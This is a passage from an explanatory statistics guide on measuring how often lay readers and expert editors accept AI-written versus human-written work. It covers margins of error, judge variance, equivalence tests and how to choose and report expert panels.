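The standard error is 1.026 × √(0.20/80 + 0.22/78) = 0.075 for lay judges and 0.5 × √(0.66/34 + 0.32/68) = 0.078 for experts. The standard error of the gap is √(0.075² + 0.078²) = 0.108, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 21 points. The true gap could plausibly be from 31 to 74 points.

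This calculation treats all the verdicts as independent, but readers and editors judge the same stories. If they tend to favour the same ones, their errors may partly cancel, which would narrow the margin a little.

The magazine should publish all four acceptance rates as well as the gap. Ratios of 150% for readers and 97% for editors would also give a gap of 53 points, even though editors would then accept AI stories almost as often as human ones. The ratio becomes unstable when few human works pass. If editors accept only eight of the 100 human stories, accepting one more or one fewer would change their ratio by over a tenth.

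### Why repeated judgments widen the margin

In practice a few editors would each read many stories, so their verdicts wouldn't be independent. An editor who is strict about everything does little harm, because strictness lowers both rates. The problem is that editors differ in how they treat AI stories compared with human ones. Suppose their individual ratios vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. This adds roughly the following to the variance of the gap:

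added variance = 20² / number of editors

Having the same editors read more stories hardly reduces this term. The table gives approximate margins, still assuming one verdict per story from each group.

| Editors | Stories of each kind | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 100 | 21 points |
| 20 | 100 | 23 points |
| 4 | 100 | 29 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 21 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 11 points |

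Having four editors read ten times as many stories improves the margin slightly more than recruiting 16 more editors would. The margins for four editors are also too narrow, because four people give a poor idea of how much editors vary.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) show in *Two Emojis of Difference* that a small panel can mislead. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis, which ignores that other judges might have disagreed with these three, found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models significant. When the researchers treated the three people as a sample of possible judges, none was significant. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 judges with the same sentences, and that with three judges no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few,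 because the models' average ratings differed no more than disagreement among three judges would produce by chance.

Extra verdicts on the same stories also add less and less information. If editors agree as much as the MFA-trained readers did on the quality of prompted models' prose (κ = 0.41), two verdicts on each of 100 stories give as much information as about 142 independent verdicts, and a hundred on each give only as much as about 240. The magazine therefore needs many stories as well as many judges. In Pavão's test, people's accuracy ranged from 26% on one picture to 87% on another, so the result of a test with only a handful of pictures could have depended heavily on which ones were chosen.

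A computer can estimate the margin without a formula. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The computer draws a new set of works at random from the real set, allowing repeats, does the same with the judges, and recalculates the result. It does this many times. For the magazine, the range containing the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps would give the margin. In a comparison based on 5,000 ratings, from a collection of chatbot conversations that every judge had rated, ignoring which judge had given which rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. The p-value was 0.019, compared with 0.045 when the researchers drew whole judges.

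### Showing that works are equally acceptable

The magazine's readers accepted 80 AI stories and 78 human ones. The difference is not significant, but that doesn't prove that they accept both kinds equally often. A non-significant result can mean that any difference is negligible, or that the sample was too small to detect one that matters (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

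An equivalence test distinguishes between these possibilities. The magazine decides in advance on the largest difference it would ignore, say 10 points in either direction. It then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in favour of the AI stories and a larger one in favour of the human stories. This comes to the same thing as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −10 and +10. For the readers, the interval is:

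2 ± 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) × 100 = −7.5 to +11.5 points

The upper end is above 10, so the test doesn't establish equivalence. If the magazine only wants to know that AI stories aren't much less acceptable, it can ignore the upper end. The lower end is above −10, so the AI stories pass this easier test, called a non-inferiority test.

A different tolerance would change the answer. Tomek and colleagues note that drug researchers treat two products as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their effects in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The interval for the readers' ratio is about 0.91 to 1.16, so the same verdicts would pass by that standard. The magazine therefore has to choose its tolerance before seeing the data.

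*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the tolerance on a practical need instead of a round number. The magazine, for example, could base it on how many extra unusable stories its editors have time to read. For software that detects seizures in newborn babies, *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) bases the tolerance on how much human experts differ from one another. With this approach, the test would be easy to pass if the experts agreed on very little.

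Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) needed a test of this kind for *Creating a digital poet*, which in one heading calls the AI and human poems indistinguishable. Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three AI poems and three by well-known poets. They labeled 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human poems as human. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +12 points, so the poems would pass the test with a tolerance of 15 points but not 10.

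Similar claims are common. In Ramos's review, the finding that psychotherapists couldn't recognize AI-written advice rests on a p-value of 0.27. *Can Humans Tell?* concludes that humans can't tell, based on a p-value of 0.38.

A convincing equivalence test requires many judgments. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives sample sizes for tolerances measured in standard deviations. For yes-or-no answers that split about evenly, a tolerance of 10 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If there is no true difference, a researcher would need 429 independent judgments of each kind of work for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Halving the tolerance raises this to 1,713. Tohar's team had 150 judgments of each kind, three from each person.

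Showing that AI stories fall well short of human ones takes far fewer stories than showing that they come close. If editors would accept 34% of AI stories and 68% of human ones, about 30 of each give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To show that AI stories are at most 10 points less acceptable, the magazine would need about 270 of each, even if the two were equally acceptable. It could start with a small expert test and pay for a large one only if the AI stories do well. It should set the rule for continuing before the small test begins.

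### Choosing experts and reporting their disagreements

The best experts are people who make the same decision in their jobs, which here means fiction editors. Chakrabarty's team used trained writers instead, reasoning that good writers are likely to be good readers too. Using editors from several magazines would also show whether a standard is shared or specific to one magazine.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) say in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine-learning researchers have lacked an agreed way to measure how well people do a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. The magazine should publish the same details about its judges.

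Editors should record their verdicts before discussing any story. The magazine can then report each editor's ratio separately, since an average of 50% can hide a split between half the panel accepting AI stories freely and the other half rejecting nearly all of them. It should also recalculate the result leaving out one editor at a time. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) did this with four experts, who scored answers to 58 simulated cases. The AI's average lead over human audiologists was 1.35 points, and it stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever expert was left out. In the emoji study, by contrast, removing one judge changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model ranged from first place to last.

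Expert time is the main cost. Experts in the test based on *New Yorker* stories earned $80 for judging four stories. At that rate, one verdict on each of 200 stories would cost $4,000, and three would cost $12,000. Office work can take much longer to judge. Reviews in GDPval averaged 109 minutes per document, so reading 200 documents once would take about 360 hours. If the magazine can afford more verdicts, it should usually hire more editors instead of giving the same few more to read.

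### Longer works, revisions and newer models

AI and human works in a test should be about the same length, unless the judges are supposed to assess length. The Bangla speakers tended to give higher ratings to models that used more emojis. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only answers with equal numbers of emojis, the model in sixth place moved to first.

Results for short works may also not apply to long ones. Suppose editors accept 90% of AI chapters and 95% of human chapters. If a book has 20 chapters and each must pass independently, the acceptance rate for AI books is (0.90 / 0.95)²⁰, or about 34%, of the rate for human books. A publisher should therefore test complete books if it can, or state that its result applies only to chapters.

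The model and the human writers have to get the same number of revisions. If the model used editors' comments to fix half of its rejected stories, the editors' ratio would rise from 50% to 99%, but only to 80% if the human writers fixed half of theirs too. The magazine could report results for first attempts and revised stories, along with the time editors spent on comments. Tohar's team gave their model seven months of expert feedback before the poetry test, so their result is weak evidence of what the model could have written unaided.

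Any result applies only to the models tested, so the magazine will have to repeat the test when new models appear. It should write new briefs each time, in case the old ones are now in training data. It also needs a new human baseline, because editors may have become stricter or more lenient. Small changes will be hard to detect. If two separate tests each have a margin of 21 points, the gap has to change by about 30 points before the change is clear.

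### When a simpler test is enough

Most organizations don't need to measure the whole gap.

| Question | Test that is enough |
|---|---|
| Can people tell that AI made the work? | A discrimination test scored with d′ |
| Which version will the audience like better? | A blind comparison by people from that audience |
| Can we use the AI's work? | Expert verdicts with a human baseline |
| Which of two AI models suits the job better? | Expert verdicts on both models' answers to the same briefs |
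| Is this one work good enough? | Review by an expert, or by several if they often disagree |
| How far do lay judges and experts differ about AI work? | The full protocol |

The full protocol is most useful to an organization that relies on customers' approval instead of expert review, because it measures how much poor work customers approve. In the invented example, readers accepted 80 AI stories and editors accepted 34, so editors must have rejected at least 46 of the stories that readers accepted.
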